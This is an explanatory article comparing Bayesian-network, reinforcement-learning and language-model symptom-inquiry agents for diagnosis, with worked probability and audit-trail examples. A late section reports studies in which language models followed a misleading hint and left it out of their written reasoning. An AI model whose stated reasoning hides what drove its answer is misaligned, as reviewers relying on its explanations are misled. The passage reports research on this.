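# Symptom-inquiry agents that combine a Bayesian network with neural components

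## How a symptom-inquiry agent works, and what a Bayesian network records

A symptom-inquiry agent is a program that asks a patient about symptoms, one question per turn, and ends by either naming a likely disease or declining to name one. It automates the start of a medical visit, when a doctor takes the patient's history and narrows the list of possible diseases before ordering tests. *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual setting as telemedicine, where the program collects the history and a doctor reviews it before deciding what to do next.

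Researchers have built the diagnostic part of symptom-inquiry agents in two main ways. One uses a Bayesian network, a graph of diseases and symptoms with a stated probability table for each, to compute how likely each disease is. The other trains a neural network, whose internal numbers have no stated medical meaning. Some agents combine the two, using a Bayesian network to infer the disease and a neural network for other work. This design is attractive because a person can trace the diagnosis back to written probabilities, though how far depends on which work the neural network does.

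### The task and its separate jobs

In *"My nose is running." "Are you also coughing?"*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) define the task for an agent that covers N symptoms and M diseases. For each symptom, the agent stores 1 if the patient has it, −1 if the patient does not, and 0 if this is unknown. At each turn, the agent either asks about one symptom or names one disease and stops, so it has N + M possible actions. With 41 symptoms and 5 diseases, that makes 46. The part of the agent that picks the action is called its policy.

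A consultation starts with what the patient volunteers, and the rest has to come from questions. *Task-oriented Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2018) presents the first public dataset for this task, taken from an online medical forum. The poster for that paper, by Liu, Wei and colleagues, reports a test that shows how much the questions can add. A standard classifier named the right disease in 59% of cases when given only the symptoms in the patient's opening message, and in 71% when also given the symptoms that came up in the conversation with the doctor.

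A symptom-inquiry agent has five tasks. It converts the patient's answer into a coded symptom, so that "can't catch my breath" becomes *dyspnea*. It then infers the disease from the coded answers, chooses the next question, decides whether to stop, and phrases the question in words the patient understands. To decide whether to stop, the agent usually compares the probability of the most probable disease with a threshold, under a limit on the number of turns. Some agents can also abstain, ending the consultation without a diagnosis because no disease is probable enough.

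A neural network can do any of these jobs, and the systems differ mainly in which ones they give it. In a deep dialogue policy, one neural network handles inference, question choice and stopping, and its designers usually train it by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). BR-Agent, the system of Liu and colleagues, infers the disease in a Bayesian network and uses a small neural network to help choose the question. It does no reading or phrasing, because its test data record symptoms as codes. In MoBayes (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the answers and phrases the questions, and the Bayesian part does the rest. In ProbMedTOD (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues, 2026), a language model is given the Bayesian network's probabilities, and it reads the answers, chooses the questions, decides when to stop and ranks the final diagnoses. The last three systems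 all combine a Bayesian network with neural components, but they differ considerably in what can be inspected.

### The disease-symptom network

The standard design comes from the Quick Medical Reference (QMR) network, a model of internal medicine with about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (Jaakkola and Jordan, 2011; first published in 1999) describes its structure. Diseases form the top layer and findings the bottom layer, with an arrow from each disease to every finding it can cause. Each disease has a prior, which is its probability before the patient has reported anything. Each arrow has a conditional probability, which is the probability of the finding given that the disease is present.

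Two assumptions keep this manageable, though neither is strictly true of real patients. The first is that, before any findings are known, having one disease makes no other disease more or less likely. The second is that, once the diseases are fixed, the findings are independent of each other, so among patients with pneumonia, those with a fever are just as likely to cough as those without.

A symptom with several possible causes needs a rule for combining them. A full probability table would need a separate entry for every combination of diseases, which for ten diseases is 1,024 entries. The noisy-OR rule needs only one number per disease plus one more. It treats each present disease as an independent chance to produce the symptom, so the symptom is missing only if every present cause fails to produce it:

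P(symptom present) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × …

The product runs over the diseases that the patient has, and each q is the probability that the disease alone would cause the symptom. If an upper respiratory infection causes cough with probability 0.6 and pneumonia does so with probability 0.9, a patient who has both diseases will cough with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.96, ignoring the leak. The leak represents causes outside the model. Provan (2013), in *Abstraction in Belief Networks*, defines it as the probability of the symptom when all its modelled causes are absent. Saley and colleagues set it to 0.001 for every symptom. They also add a third layer above the diseases, for risk factors such as habits and recent travel, and apply the same rule there.

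Exact inference in such a network takes a lot of computation, because a cough might come from any combination of diseases and the program has to sum over all these combinations. The work grows exponentially with the number of findings present. Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that, for a set of difficult published cases, the best exact method of the time would need an average of 50 years per case. Absent findings don't cause this exponential growth, and findings nobody has asked about don't change the probabilities.

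Most symptom-inquiry agents avoid the cost by assuming that the patient has exactly one of the listed diseases. Guan and Baral (2022), in *A Bayesian Approach for Medical Inquiry and Disease Inference*, whose system has no neural part, show what this buys. The priors now add up to one, only one cause is ever active, and noisy-OR shrinks to a single conditional probability (plus the leak, if there is one). Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of a disease after taking the answers so far into account:

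P(disease | answers) = prior × P(answer 1 | disease) × P(answer 2 | disease) × … ÷ total

To get the total, the program calculates the same product for every disease and adds the results. For a "no", it uses one minus the conditional probability. The calculation takes one multiplication per answer for each disease, so a computer finishes it immediately and a person can check it with a calculator.

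Assuming that a patient has only one disease is a considerable medical limitation, because more than half of people aged 65 and over have two or more conditions at once, according to research cited by Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) in *CLIMB*. Under this assumption, a patient's pneumonia and heart failure are treated as alternatives, so any evidence for one lowers the probability of the other. The posterior probabilities of the listed diseases also sum to one even when the patient has a disease that isn't listed.

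### A worked example

Take an agent that knows three diseases and three symptoms, with the illustrative probabilities below. Lung rales are crackling sounds in the chest.

| Disease | Prior | Cough | Lung rales | Fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper respiratory infection | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Pneumonia | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Hand-foot-and-mouth disease | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The agent always opens by asking about cough, and this patient answers yes. Multiplying each disease's prior by the probability of cough given that disease yields 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for the respiratory infection, 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for pneumonia and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for hand-foot-and-mouth disease. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.61, gives posteriors of 0.689, 0.295 and 0.016. The probability of pneumonia has risen from 0.2 to 0.295, but the respiratory infection is still the most probable because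 its prior was much higher.

To choose the next question, the agent needs a measure of its remaining uncertainty, usually entropy in bits. Entropy is the sum of each probability multiplied by its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. It is zero when one disease has probability 1, and one bit when two diseases each have probability 0.5. The cough lowers the entropy from 1.157 bits under the priors to 0.988 bits.

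The expected information gain of a question is the average fall in entropy that its answer would bring, and the agent computes it before asking. For each possible answer, it works out how likely that answer is and what the posteriors would then be. For lung rales, the chance of a "yes" is 0.689 × 0.05 + 0.295 × 0.7 + 0.016 × 0.01, or about 0.241. A "yes" would move the posteriors to 0.143, 0.857 and 0.001, with an entropy of 0.599 bits. A "no" would move them to 0.862, 0.117 and 0.021, with an entropy of 0.665 bits. The average entropy, weighted by the chance of each answer, is 0.649 bits, so the expected gain is 0.988 − 0.649, or about 0.34 bits. The expected gain for fever is only 0.06 bits.

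| Next question | Chance of "yes" | Entropy after "yes" | Entropy after "no" | Average entropy | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung rales | 0.241 | 0.599 | 0.665 | 0.649 | 0.338 |
| Fever | 0.595 | 1.118 | 0.636 | 0.923 | 0.065 |

So the agent asks about lung rales, even though "yes" is the less likely answer. Rales are fourteen times as common in pneumonia as in the respiratory infection, and those are the two diseases that remain likely. Fever is common in both. It is most common in hand-foot-and-mouth disease, but the cough has already nearly ruled that out. A "yes" to fever would raise the agent's uncertainty from 0.988 to 1.118 bits, because it would bring the probabilities of the two likely diseases closer together. A single answer can increase uncertainty in this way, but the average uncertainty over all possible answers is never higher than the uncertainty before the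 question.

Expected information gain is computed only one question ahead, so it undervalues a question that is useful only in combination with a later one. It also gives no extra weight to severe diseases, whereas doctors, as Fansi Tchango and colleagues point out, often ask questions specifically to rule them out.

### The audit trail

Suppose the patient does have lung rales, and the agent's threshold for a diagnosis is 0.90. Pneumonia stands at 0.857, so the agent asks its one remaining question, about fever, and the patient says yes. The consultation leaves this record:

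| Turn | Question | Reason | Answer | Respiratory infection | Pneumonia | Hand-foot-and-mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | priors | none | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 1 | Cough | fixed opening question | yes | 0.689 | 0.295 | 0.016 |
| 2 | Lung rales | gain of 0.34 bits, against 0.06 for fever | yes | 0.143 | 0.857 | 0.001 |
| 3 | Fever | only question left, gain of 0.04 bits | yes | 0.094 | 0.905 | 0.001 |
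| End | none | 0.905 is above 0.90 | diagnosis: pneumonia | | | |

This audit trail records the evidence, posterior, question and reason at each turn, so anyone with the probability table can recompute the decision. Kesmen and colleagues describe a similar record for MoBayes, with the prior, evidence and posterior at every turn.

An auditor can use it to check the arithmetic and to test how different answers or probabilities would change the diagnosis. If the patient had denied having a fever, the probability of pneumonia would have ended at 0.706, and the agent would have abstained. A doctor might also object that lung rales occur in 20% of respiratory infections instead of 5%. Changing only that entry and keeping the same three answers gives pneumonia a probability of 0.705, and the agent again makes no diagnosis. The auditor then knows that the decision depends on that entry and can look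 for evidence about it. A deep dialogue policy can't be checked this way, because none of its internal numbers estimates how often lung rales occur.

The Bayesian network's record starts with the coded answer. If the agent coded "my chest feels noisy" as lung rales when the patient meant something else, the network would calculate every later figure correctly from a wrong input. To catch the error, a reviewer would also need the patient's own words.

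### Calibration

A wrong probability table gives wrong probabilities even when the arithmetic is correct. The test for this is calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the diagnosis is right. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, define it for clinical risk models as the extent to which predicted probabilities align with true ones. According to *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, roughly seven in ten of the patients to whom a model assigns a 70% risk should go on to have the outcome. Similarly, about nine in ten of the diagnoses that the agent above makes at 0.90 should be correct.

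Calibration is commonly summarized by expected calibration error. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), a study of language models as diagnosticians, computes it by sorting predictions into ten equal bands of confidence. The error is the average gap between a band's average confidence and its share of correct diagnoses, weighted by the number of predictions in each band. If an agent makes 60 diagnoses at an average confidence of 0.95 and gets 51 right (85%), and makes 40 at an average of 0.75 and gets 28 right (70%), the gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

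Checking calibration only at the final answer can miss errors at earlier turns. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) proposes measuring calibration error separately at each turn of a conversation. This suits symptom-inquiry agents well, because many of them compare confidence with a threshold after every answer, and an inflated posterior that crosses the threshold on turn three ends the consultation too early.

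A Bayesian network's probabilities can be poorly calibrated, and the independence assumption is a recurring cause. Suppose the table above listed "lung rales" and "crackles" as two symptoms with identical probabilities. They are the same thing, so a patient with one would say yes to both, and the network would count one piece of evidence twice. After the cough, the probability of pneumonia would rise to 0.988 instead of 0.857 and pass the threshold. Closely related symptoms, which are common in medicine, cause the same error to a lesser degree.

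### Test data and simulated patients

Three datasets recur in the tests of these systems.

| Dataset | Cases | Diseases | Symptoms | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzhi | 710 | 4 | 66 | Chinese online pediatric consultations |
| Dxy | 527 | 5 | 41 | Chinese online pediatric consultations |
| DDXPlus | about 1.3 million | 49 | 110, plus 113 items of medical history | synthetic |

The Muzhi dataset, from Wei and colleagues, covers infantile diarrhea, functional dyspepsia (indigestion), upper respiratory infection and bronchitis. *End-to-End Knowledge-Routed Relational Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Dxy dataset, which covers allergic rhinitis, upper respiratory infection, pneumonia, hand-foot-and-mouth disease and diarrhea. Both datasets divide each patient's symptoms into explicit ones, from the opening message, and implicit ones,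 from the conversation that followed. The agent receives the explicit symptoms at the start and has to find the rest. Symptom recall is the share of a patient's symptoms that the agent finds by asking.

Both datasets are real but very small. The usual test sets hold 142 cases for Muzhi and 104 for Dxy. At 80% accuracy on Dxy, the margin of error from chance is about eight percentage points either way, which is larger than many published differences between systems. Guan and Baral also found that in each dataset, three symptoms occur with a particular disease in the test cases but never in the training cases, which hurts a network whose probabilities come from counting. Liu and colleagues had three doctors judge, on a scale from 0 to 2, whether the listed symptoms supported the diagnosis. Muzhi averaged 1.60 and Dxy 1.54.

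DDXPlus solves the problem of size but has other problems. Fansi Tchango and colleagues generated its patients from a proprietary medical knowledge base, restricted to diseases that involve cough, sore throat or breathing problems. For each patient they drew a disease, then drew most symptoms independently given the disease, age and sex. A Bayesian network makes close to the same assumption, so DDXPlus somewhat favors such a network. They also adjusted the disease frequencies, raising very low yearly rates to 10% and cutting very high ones to 100%, so that a few common diseases would not dominate the dataset. They discarded patients whose disease was not among the candidates produced by an existing commercial diagnosis program, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. Every patient has exactly one disease, so DDXPlus cannot be used to measure the errors caused by assuming that patients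 have only one.

In these tests, a patient simulator replaces the real patient. It is a program that answers the agent's questions from a stored case. For Muzhi and Dxy, it replies "true" or "false", or "not sure" if the case does not mention the symptom. A Muzhi case records about three implicit symptoms on average, out of more than 60 that the agent could ask about, so a question picked at random gets a definite answer about one time in twenty and "not sure" the rest of the time. A symptom is missing from a case when it never came up in the original conversation, so nobody can tell whether the child had it.

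Newer simulators use a language model that reads the stored case and answers in sentences. The simulator that Kesmen and colleagues describe is instructed to report listed findings faithfully, say "I'm not sure" about anything unlisted, and never reveal the diagnosis. It can also play a distrustful, rambling or confused patient. Saley and colleagues' standard simulator instead answers "no" when the patient's record does not mention a fact. They also test a noisy version that sometimes guesses or expresses uncertainty.

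A Bayesian network treats the replies "no" and "not sure" very differently. In the worked example, suppose the stored case doesn't mention lung rales. The probability of pneumonia stays at 0.295 if the simulator replies "not sure", but falls to 0.117 if it replies "no". If the patient has pneumonia and the doctor never recorded the chest sounds, a "no" makes the disease much harder to diagnose, and the audit trail will show a denial that the patient never made.

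## Deep neural dialogue policies for diagnosis

A deep dialogue policy learns what to ask through thousands of practice consultations with a patient simulator, which draws on stored cases. It receives a reward or a penalty for each outcome. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to make rewarded actions more likely, but none of these numbers has a stated medical meaning. Agents with a Bayesian network are a response to this design. The design has also changed since 2018, first with transformers and then with large language models that run the whole consultation.

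### The deep Q-network of 2018

The system that Wei, Liu and colleagues built for the Muzhi data became a standard point of comparison. Its input is a list of numbers describing the conversation so far. Each symptom is coded 1 for "yes", −1 for "no", −2 for "not sure" and 0 if nobody has raised it. The list also holds each side's last action and the turn number. Because the network's first layer multiplies each code by a weight, "not sure" enters as a "no" of double strength, and training has to undo this, whereas in a Bayesian network the same reply leaves the probabilities unchanged.

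The network outputs a score for every action the agent can take, and the agent takes the one with the highest score. The actions include both questions, such as "ask about fever", and diagnoses, such as "diagnose bronchitis". For Muzhi there are 70, not counting courtesies such as thanking the patient. The agent stops asking questions when a diagnosis scores highest.

Such a network is called a deep Q-network. Each score estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. The agent earns 44 points for a correct diagnosis, loses 22 for a wrong one or for reaching the limit of 22 turns, and loses 1 for every turn along the way. Rewards one step later count for 0.9 of their value. Suppose the agent asks about phlegm, and the best score available after the answer is 30. The target for that question is then −1 + 0.9 × 30 = 26, so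 if the network had scored it at 20, training raises the score. During training, one action in ten is random, so that the agent also tries questions it would otherwise never ask.

On the test cases, the agent named the right disease 65% of the time, in an average of 5.11 turns. An agent acting at random was right 6% of the time, and one following handwritten rules was right 23% of the time. A standard classifier scored 59% from the opening message alone and 71% with every recorded symptom, so the agent's questions provided about half of the possible 12-point improvement.

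Agents of this kind tend to stop too soon. Wang, Kwan and colleagues (2023) report in *CoAD* that most of these agents ask about only one or two symptoms before diagnosing, which they attribute to the one-point penalty per turn. With the 2018 settings, the discount of 0.9 matters more. If an agent has probability p of being right, diagnosing now gives an expected reward of 44p − 22(1 − p), or 66p − 22, which is 24.2 points at p = 0.70. Asking one more question first gives −1 + 0.9 × (66p′ − 22), where p′ is the average chance of being right after the answer. This exceeds 24.2 only if p′ is above 0.758, so the question has to raise accuracy by almost six percentage points, compared with 1.5 without the discount. Few questions can raise it by six points on Muzhi, where the simulator usually replies "not sure".

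### What one decision reveals

Suppose a parent reports that a child has a cough, and the trained network produces the following scores (the numbers are illustrative).

| Action | Score | Probability implied by the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about phlegm | 21 | |
| Ask about fever | 19 | |
| Diagnose bronchitis | 18 | 0.61 |
| Diagnose upper respiratory infection | 14 | 0.55 |
| Diagnose infantile diarrhea | −15 | 0.11 |
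| Diagnose functional dyspepsia | −17 | 0.08 |

When the agent asks about phlegm, an auditor can see that this question scored three points higher than an immediate diagnosis of bronchitis. With a copy of the network, the auditor can also reproduce the scores exactly or see how a different answer changes them.

The scores for the diagnoses also imply probabilities. A diagnosis earns 66p − 22 on average, so adding 22 to a perfectly trained network's score and dividing by 66 gives p. The last column shows the values calculated this way. Training does not force them to sum to 1, and they add up to well over 1 even though each child in the dataset has exactly one of the four diseases.

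The score of 21 for phlegm is harder to interpret because it combines the chance of a "yes", the value of all later questions and the chance of a correct diagnosis at the end. Phlegm may score well because it separates bronchitis from an upper respiratory infection, or because doctors on that website usually recorded it, so the simulator tends to give a definite answer. Either would increase the reward, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

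The neural network computes all its scores in parallel from the same internal values. It has no step that derives a question from an estimate of the diseases, so the 0.61 for bronchitis did not lead to the question either. In the earlier worked example, by contrast, the 0.34 bits for lung rales came from the posteriors of 0.689 and 0.295 and the table entries for rales, and an auditor who disputes any of these numbers can recompute the choice.

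### Reinforcement learning after 2018

Tang and colleagues first framed questioning and diagnosis as a single reinforcement learning problem in 2016, using a simulated environment. Wei, Liu and colleagues objected that this approach needed people to group the diseases beforehand, and that simulated data could not reflect real patients.

Most later systems tried to reduce wasted trial and error. REFUEL (2018) gives the agent extra rewards to guide its search. It also teaches the agent which symptoms occur together by training it to reconstruct a patient's full set of symptoms from the few it knows. KR-DS (Xu et al., 2019) adds a graph of medical knowledge and a component that encodes relations between symptoms and diseases. Both feed into a Q-network, so medical knowledge influences the scores that the agent still uses to choose its actions.

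GAMP (2020) trains two networks against each other. One proposes questions, and the other scores them to provide part of the reward. According to *A Benchmark for Automatic Medical Consultation System* (2022), this discourages random guesses at symptoms. GAMP also rewards questions with high mutual information, which measures how much an answer would reveal about the disease. This is the same quantity as expected information gain, but GAMP uses it to shape the policy during training, and the trained agent picks questions without reporting a gain for each.

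A single list of actions becomes hard to manage as the number of diseases and symptoms grows. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2020) split the policy into two levels in *Task-oriented Dialogue System for Automatic Disease Diagnosis via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. A "master" network selects which of several lower networks acts next. Some of these select symptoms to ask about, and another classifies the disease. An auditor can see which network acted, but the master network's choice again depends on learned scores.

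*BSODA* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2022) compared its system, which does not use reinforcement learning, with REFUEL and GAMP on the two small datasets.

| System | Muzhi accuracy | Dxy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| REFUEL | 71.8% | 75.7% |
| GAMP | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| BSODA | 73.1% | 80.2% |

On Muzhi, the best and worst of the three results differ by about two patients out of 142. On Dxy, BSODA leads GAMP by three or four patients out of 104. He et al. report a margin of 0.5 points or less for BSODA's figures, but this covers only variation between repeated runs on the same patients and excludes the effect of which patients happened to be in the test set. All three Muzhi results are close to the 71% that a standard classifier reached in 2018 when given every recorded symptom, so better questioning may not improve results much on that dataset.

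### Transformers that generate the symptoms

*Diaformer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) treats a consultation as a sequence to be continued, instead of using reinforcement learning. Its transformer, the type of network behind language models, starts from the symptoms in the opening message and predicts the ones that came up later in the real conversation. At each turn it gives every remaining symptom a probability and asks about the most probable one. It stops when the probability of an "end" symbol exceeds 0.9, or when the highest probability among the remaining symptoms falls below a threshold (0.009 on Muzhi). A separate output then predicts the disease.

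A patient's symptoms have no natural order, but a sequence model would learn whatever order they had in the training data. Chen and colleagues therefore train the network on shuffled symptoms to predict all the remaining ones at once.

These probabilities are easier to read than Q-scores, but they measure how likely a symptom is to appear in the rest of the case record. A symptom that doctors ask about routinely can score high even if the answer would barely change the diagnosis. The model doesn't use its disease output to choose the question.

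Diaformer improved on earlier systems by 1% on Muzhi, 6% on Dxy and 11.5% on a synthetic dataset with 90 diseases. The gain on Muzhi amounts to one or two patients, and the gain on Dxy to about six. Chen and colleagues also averaged the best test-set result from each of five runs, which tends to overstate accuracy. The synthetic test set has 6,000 cases, so the gain there is much harder to attribute to chance.

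CoAD, by Wang and colleagues, builds on this design. They noticed that Diaformer's disease classifier learns from complete symptom lists but has to work with partial ones in use. They therefore attached the disease label to partial lists as well, and report an average gain of 2.3% over the previous best results on four datasets. They also found that when turns are limited, higher symptom recall tends to come with lower diagnostic accuracy. An agent that finds more symptoms ends up with a longer list than most of its training examples, which can make its diagnosis worse. A Bayesian network does not have this particular problem because it applies the same formula however many answers it has.

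### BSODA: an information measure without a readable table

BSODA comes closest to the Bayesian design. It has one part for questions and another for the diagnosis, and it chooses each question by how much the answer should reveal about the disease. Its measure comes from EDDI, a general method for deciding which missing piece of data to collect next:

R(s) = average over possible answers to s of KL[P(disease | answer, known symptoms) ‖ P(disease | known symptoms)]

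KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities differs from another. In the worked example, a "yes" to lung rales moves the disease probabilities by 0.99 bits and a "no" by 0.13 bits. The average, weighted by the chances of each answer (0.241 and 0.759), is 0.338 bits. This equals the expected information gain calculated earlier from entropy, because the two formulas are equivalent.

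The difference lies in where the probabilities come from. EDDI and BSODA use a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses the known answers into a short list of numbers, z, with an uncertainty for each. The decoder turns such a list back into a probability for every symptom and disease. Computing R(s) directly with these networks would take too long, so EDDI measures movement in z, known as the latent space:

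R̂(s) = average KL[q(z | answer, known) ‖ q(z | known)] − average KL[q(z | disease, answer, known) ‖ q(z | disease, known)]

The encoder supplies each q. The first term measures how far the answer would move z, and the second measures how far it would move z if the disease were already known. Subtracting the second term removes information that has no bearing on the diagnosis, so a symptom that shifts z equally in both cases scores zero.

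BSODA's encoder turns each answer into a mean and a variance for every number in z, then averages the means, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. Suppose one of these numbers starts with mean 0 and variance 1, and the encoder turns a report of a cough into mean 2 and variance 0.5. The weights are 1 and 2, so the new mean is (0 × 1 + 2 × 2) ÷ 3 = 1.33. An auditor could check this calculation and see which answer moved the number most, but nobody can say what 1.33 means for the patient.

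To make BSODA fast enough for an online service, He and colleagues added shortcuts that cut the time per question from 32.5 seconds to 0.45 seconds in one test. One shortcut ignores the value of a "no" answer, since patients have few of the possible symptoms and they wanted the agent to look for those. For a question about lung rales, this would reduce the calculated information gain from 0.338 bits to 0.239. The reduction is greater for questions meant mainly to rule out a disease, so the score BSODA uses can differ considerably from the true information gain.

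A separate self-attention network, related to the transformer, makes the diagnosis. It starts from a readable table of the probability of each symptom given each disease, estimated from counts in data or taken from medical sources. The table sets the initial strength of the network's internal connections, and training penalizes large departures from it. Further layers then compute the disease probabilities using learned weights, so correcting one entry in the table would not predictably correct the diagnosis.

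BSODA also has a rule for stopping. It samples the unknown symptoms from the autoencoder's probabilities many times (100 in most tests) and runs the diagnosis network on each completed case. It stops when the leading disease's average probability exceeds every other disease's average by more than three times that other disease's standard deviation. For example, if the leading disease averages 0.62 and the only other disease averages 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.08, the threshold is 0.54 and the agent stops. If the standard deviation is 0.12 instead, the threshold is 0.66 and the agent asks another question.

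BSODA's advantage over REFUEL was largest on large problems. On a synthetic task with 1,000 rare diseases, it ranked the right disease first in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for REFUEL, and asked fewer questions. On another synthetic task, with 200 diseases, replacing the separate diagnosis network's disease probabilities with the autoencoder's lowered accuracy from 56% to 47%. BSODA was less accurate on real patients, ranking the right disease first in 34% of 83 rare-disease cases after training only on synthetic ones.

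He and colleagues also describe one consultation from Dxy, about a 21-month-old infant coughing up phlegm. REFUEL asked about a runny nose, green stool, fever and excessive breathing, and wrongly diagnosed an upper respiratory infection. BSODA asked about fever, nose rubbing and allergic symptoms, then about moist rales and difficult breathing, the two findings that pointed to pneumonia. The authors say that it asked about nose rubbing and allergies to exclude allergic rhinitis. The order of the questions makes this plausible, but they show no disease probabilities from the consultation to support it. They also appear to have kept the shortcut that gives no credit for a "no", so exclusion is an unlikely reason for the scores.

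A log of BSODA could therefore show a disease probability, a score for each question and a reason for stopping at every turn. This covers most of an audit trail and is much more than a Q-network provides. However, a doctor who disagrees with a probability has no table entry to dispute. The question scores and the diagnosis also come from different networks, which may imply different probabilities for the same disease.

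### Language models that run the whole consultation

The systems above exchange coded symptoms with a simulator, but a large language model can talk to a patient in ordinary sentences and do every job of a symptom-inquiry agent by itself. The best-studied example is AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system from Google. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues trained it on medical questions, transcripts of real visits and simulated consultations in which copies of AMIE played the doctor, the patient and a critic (*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, 2025).

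Before sending each reply, AMIE writes an analysis with a summary of the patient's symptoms, the likely diseases, the missing information and its level of confidence. It then uses the analysis and the conversation to draft a reply or question, and revises the draft for accuracy, tone and format.

Tu and colleagues compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors on 159 scenarios. Trained actors played the patients over text chat, without being told whether they were talking to AMIE or a doctor. AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors' at every length from one to ten. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. The doctors were not used to text chat, and nearly all the scenarios involved a disease, whereas much of primary care is ruling disease out.

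In one follow-up test, AMIE made diagnoses from transcripts of the doctors' consultations. It was about as accurate as with its own consultations, and more accurate than the doctors who had asked the questions. AMIE's advantage therefore came from interpreting the answers, a task the hybrid systems give to a Bayesian network.

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, published in *Nature* in June 2026, compared a later version of AMIE with 21 doctors over three visits per patient. Specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of first visits, compared with 72% for the doctors. In August, *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) announced a version that consults by video, again with actors.

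*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with 100 real patients before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and in 75% it was among the first three entries. Independent raters found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's lists and the doctors', but the doctors had received AMIE's transcript and list before seeing the patient, which weakens the comparison. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints. Google has since begun a nationwide randomized study with Included Health, a US healthcare provider.

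Like AMIE, the agents in *SymptomAI* (2026) did well. In that study, 13,917 people each talked to one of five agents built on a Google language model. On 517 cases that clinicians reviewed, the agents' first five suggestions included the correct diagnosis more often than the comparison clinicians' first five did.

These trials are a much broader test than Muzhi or Dxy, with realistic conversations and many more diseases. Beating a Q-network from 2018 is not enough to show that an agent with a Bayesian network is more accurate.

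### Whether the written reasoning is a record

AMIE's analysis looks like an audit trail because AMIE writes down the evidence, the likely diseases and what it still needs to know before it asks a question. Later versions also store a summary and a current list of diagnoses throughout the conversation. These records give a reviewer much more to read than a Q-network's scores.

AMIE's list of diseases still differs from a Bayesian record because the model generates it as text, and no formula connects it to the symptoms above it or the question below it. In a Bayesian network, the posterior follows from the table and the answers, and the question follows from the posterior. AMIE's model takes the whole conversation as input again when it writes the question, so the question need not follow from the list. In the disease management version, a background process updates the stored list only periodically,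 so the list may also lag behind the conversation.

Researchers have tested whether language models' written reasoning drives their answers, though mostly on exam questions. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 such questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing one step of the reasoning changed the answer only about 10% of the time. This is weak evidence on its own, since a sound argument can survive the loss of one step. Their other test provides stronger evidence. When they added a hint that pointed to a wrong option, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time, so a reviewer reading the explanations that omitted it would not have seen what changed the answer.

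Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited the questions given to models, for example by changing "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic". For 72.9% of the edits, the model's reasoning did not mention the change and its answer stayed the same. Two clinicians who reviewed a sample judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of cases, so the main concern is that the reasoning omitted the change, rather than that the answer stayed the same. The 72.9% figure may not hold for the best current models, because most of the models tested were small and the commercial ones did not expose their reasoning text.

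A correct diagnosis does not show that its explanation is faithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that explanations often influenced the answer less when it was correct than when it was wrong.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) concludes more favorably that its results rule out superficial pattern-matching. Across ten models and 3,033 pairings of model and hospital case, scores for diagnosis and for written reasoning had a correlation of 0.85. But the reasoning scores measured how well each explanation cited the patient's data and matched an expert panel's explanation. A model could score high on both by reaching the right diagnosis through pattern-matching and then writing an excellent justification for it.

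None of these studies tested a consultation in which the model chooses its own questions. The disease management study includes examples of AMIE's reasoning and warns that they may contain hidden errors, but leaves measuring those errors to future work. Because AMIE stores its list of diagnoses as separate text, a researcher could directly test whether the list affects its questions by replacing the leading diagnosis, keeping the conversation the same, and seeing whether the next question changes. If it rarely does, the list is a poor explanation of AMIE's choice of questions.

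## Guan and Baral's system: a Bayesian network with no neural part

Guan and Baral use a Bayesian network to infer the disease, choose the questions and decide when to stop. Because their system has no neural network, its results show how well the Bayesian part of a hybrid agent performs by itself. The Bayesian network's structure comes from a 1980s medical knowledge base.

### The QMR knowledge base

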